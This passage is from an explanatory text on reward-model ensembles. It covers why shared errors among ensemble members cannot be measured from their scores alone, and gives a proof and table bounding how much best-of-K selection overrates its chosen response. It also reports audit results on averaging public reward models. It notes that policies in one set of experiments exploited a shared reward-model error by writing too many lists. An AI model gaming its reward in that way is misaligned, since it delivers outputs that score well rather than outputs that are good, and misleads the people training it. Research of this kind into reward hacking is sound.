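The size of the shared error cannot be calculated from the members' scores alone. Suppose all five reward models prefer longer answers. Longer answers may be better, or the models may share a bias. The scores are the same either way, and so is every statistic computed from them. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary function of the response to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. The policies that learned to write too many lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments exploited a shared error of this kind. Adding more members or strengthening the penalty would not have fixed it.

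Measuring shared error requires an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or an exact check of the answer. Errors in that measure also look like shared errors, so Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures with independent errors. Their method multiplies the members' apparent errors under one measure by those under the other, then averages the products over responses, which cancels the noise in both measures.

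Finding two suitable measures is difficult. The scores of two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the models tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

### How much a search can exploit

Best-of-K picks the response with the highest mean score, so it favours responses whose mean score is too high. Let v be the variance of the error in the mean score. Afrin and Shihab prove that, if large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the selected response's mean score is too high by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from a constant that depends on the prompt.

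The proof bounds the largest of the K errors. For any positive t, the exponential of t times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials for all K errors. Taking expectations and logarithms gives a bound of (log K)/t + tv/2, which is smallest at t = √(2 log K/v). With σ² = 1, the bounds are:

| Ensemble | K = 16 | K = 1,000 | K = 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 2.35 | 3.72 | 4.34 |
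| Five models, correlation 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.88 | 3.36 |
| Unlimited models, correlation 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.63 | 3.07 |
| Five models, independent errors | 1.05 | 1.66 | 1.94 |

The bound grows slowly as the search gets larger. At a correlation of 0.5, adding more than five models barely lowers it. The selected response's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the bound, but this shortfall can grow much faster if large errors are more common than the proof assumes. The result also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the assumption about errors holds at every step, which reinforcement learning does not guarantee.

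Afrin and Shihab's audit of public reward models used the held-out model to measure how much best-of-K exploits reward models' errors in practice. When picking the best of 32 responses from one small language model, a single reward model overrated its choice by 1.19 on a standardised scale, and an average of four did so by 0.80. With another language model, the figures were 1.27 and 0.69. The chosen response's shortfall in quality from the best candidate shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 with the first language model and from 1.72 to 1.45 with the second. Averaging therefore reduced overrating without making the choices much better. The audit compared only one reward model with one group of four, so some of the difference may reflect which models they were.

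Their test on school mathematics avoided this problem by trying every combination of five reward models, though the answers came from a very weak language model. Using all five reward models instead of one reduced the overrating by 0.107. The two conservative rules, taking the minimum and penalising uncertainty, led to more overrating than the plain mean did.

They also derived a guarantee that requires only that scores fall within a known range, not that errors resemble a normal distribution. It was valid on the mathematics problems but useless, because with 80 pairs of answers for calibration it could not rule out even the largest possible error. They estimate that useful precision would take about 100,000 pairs.
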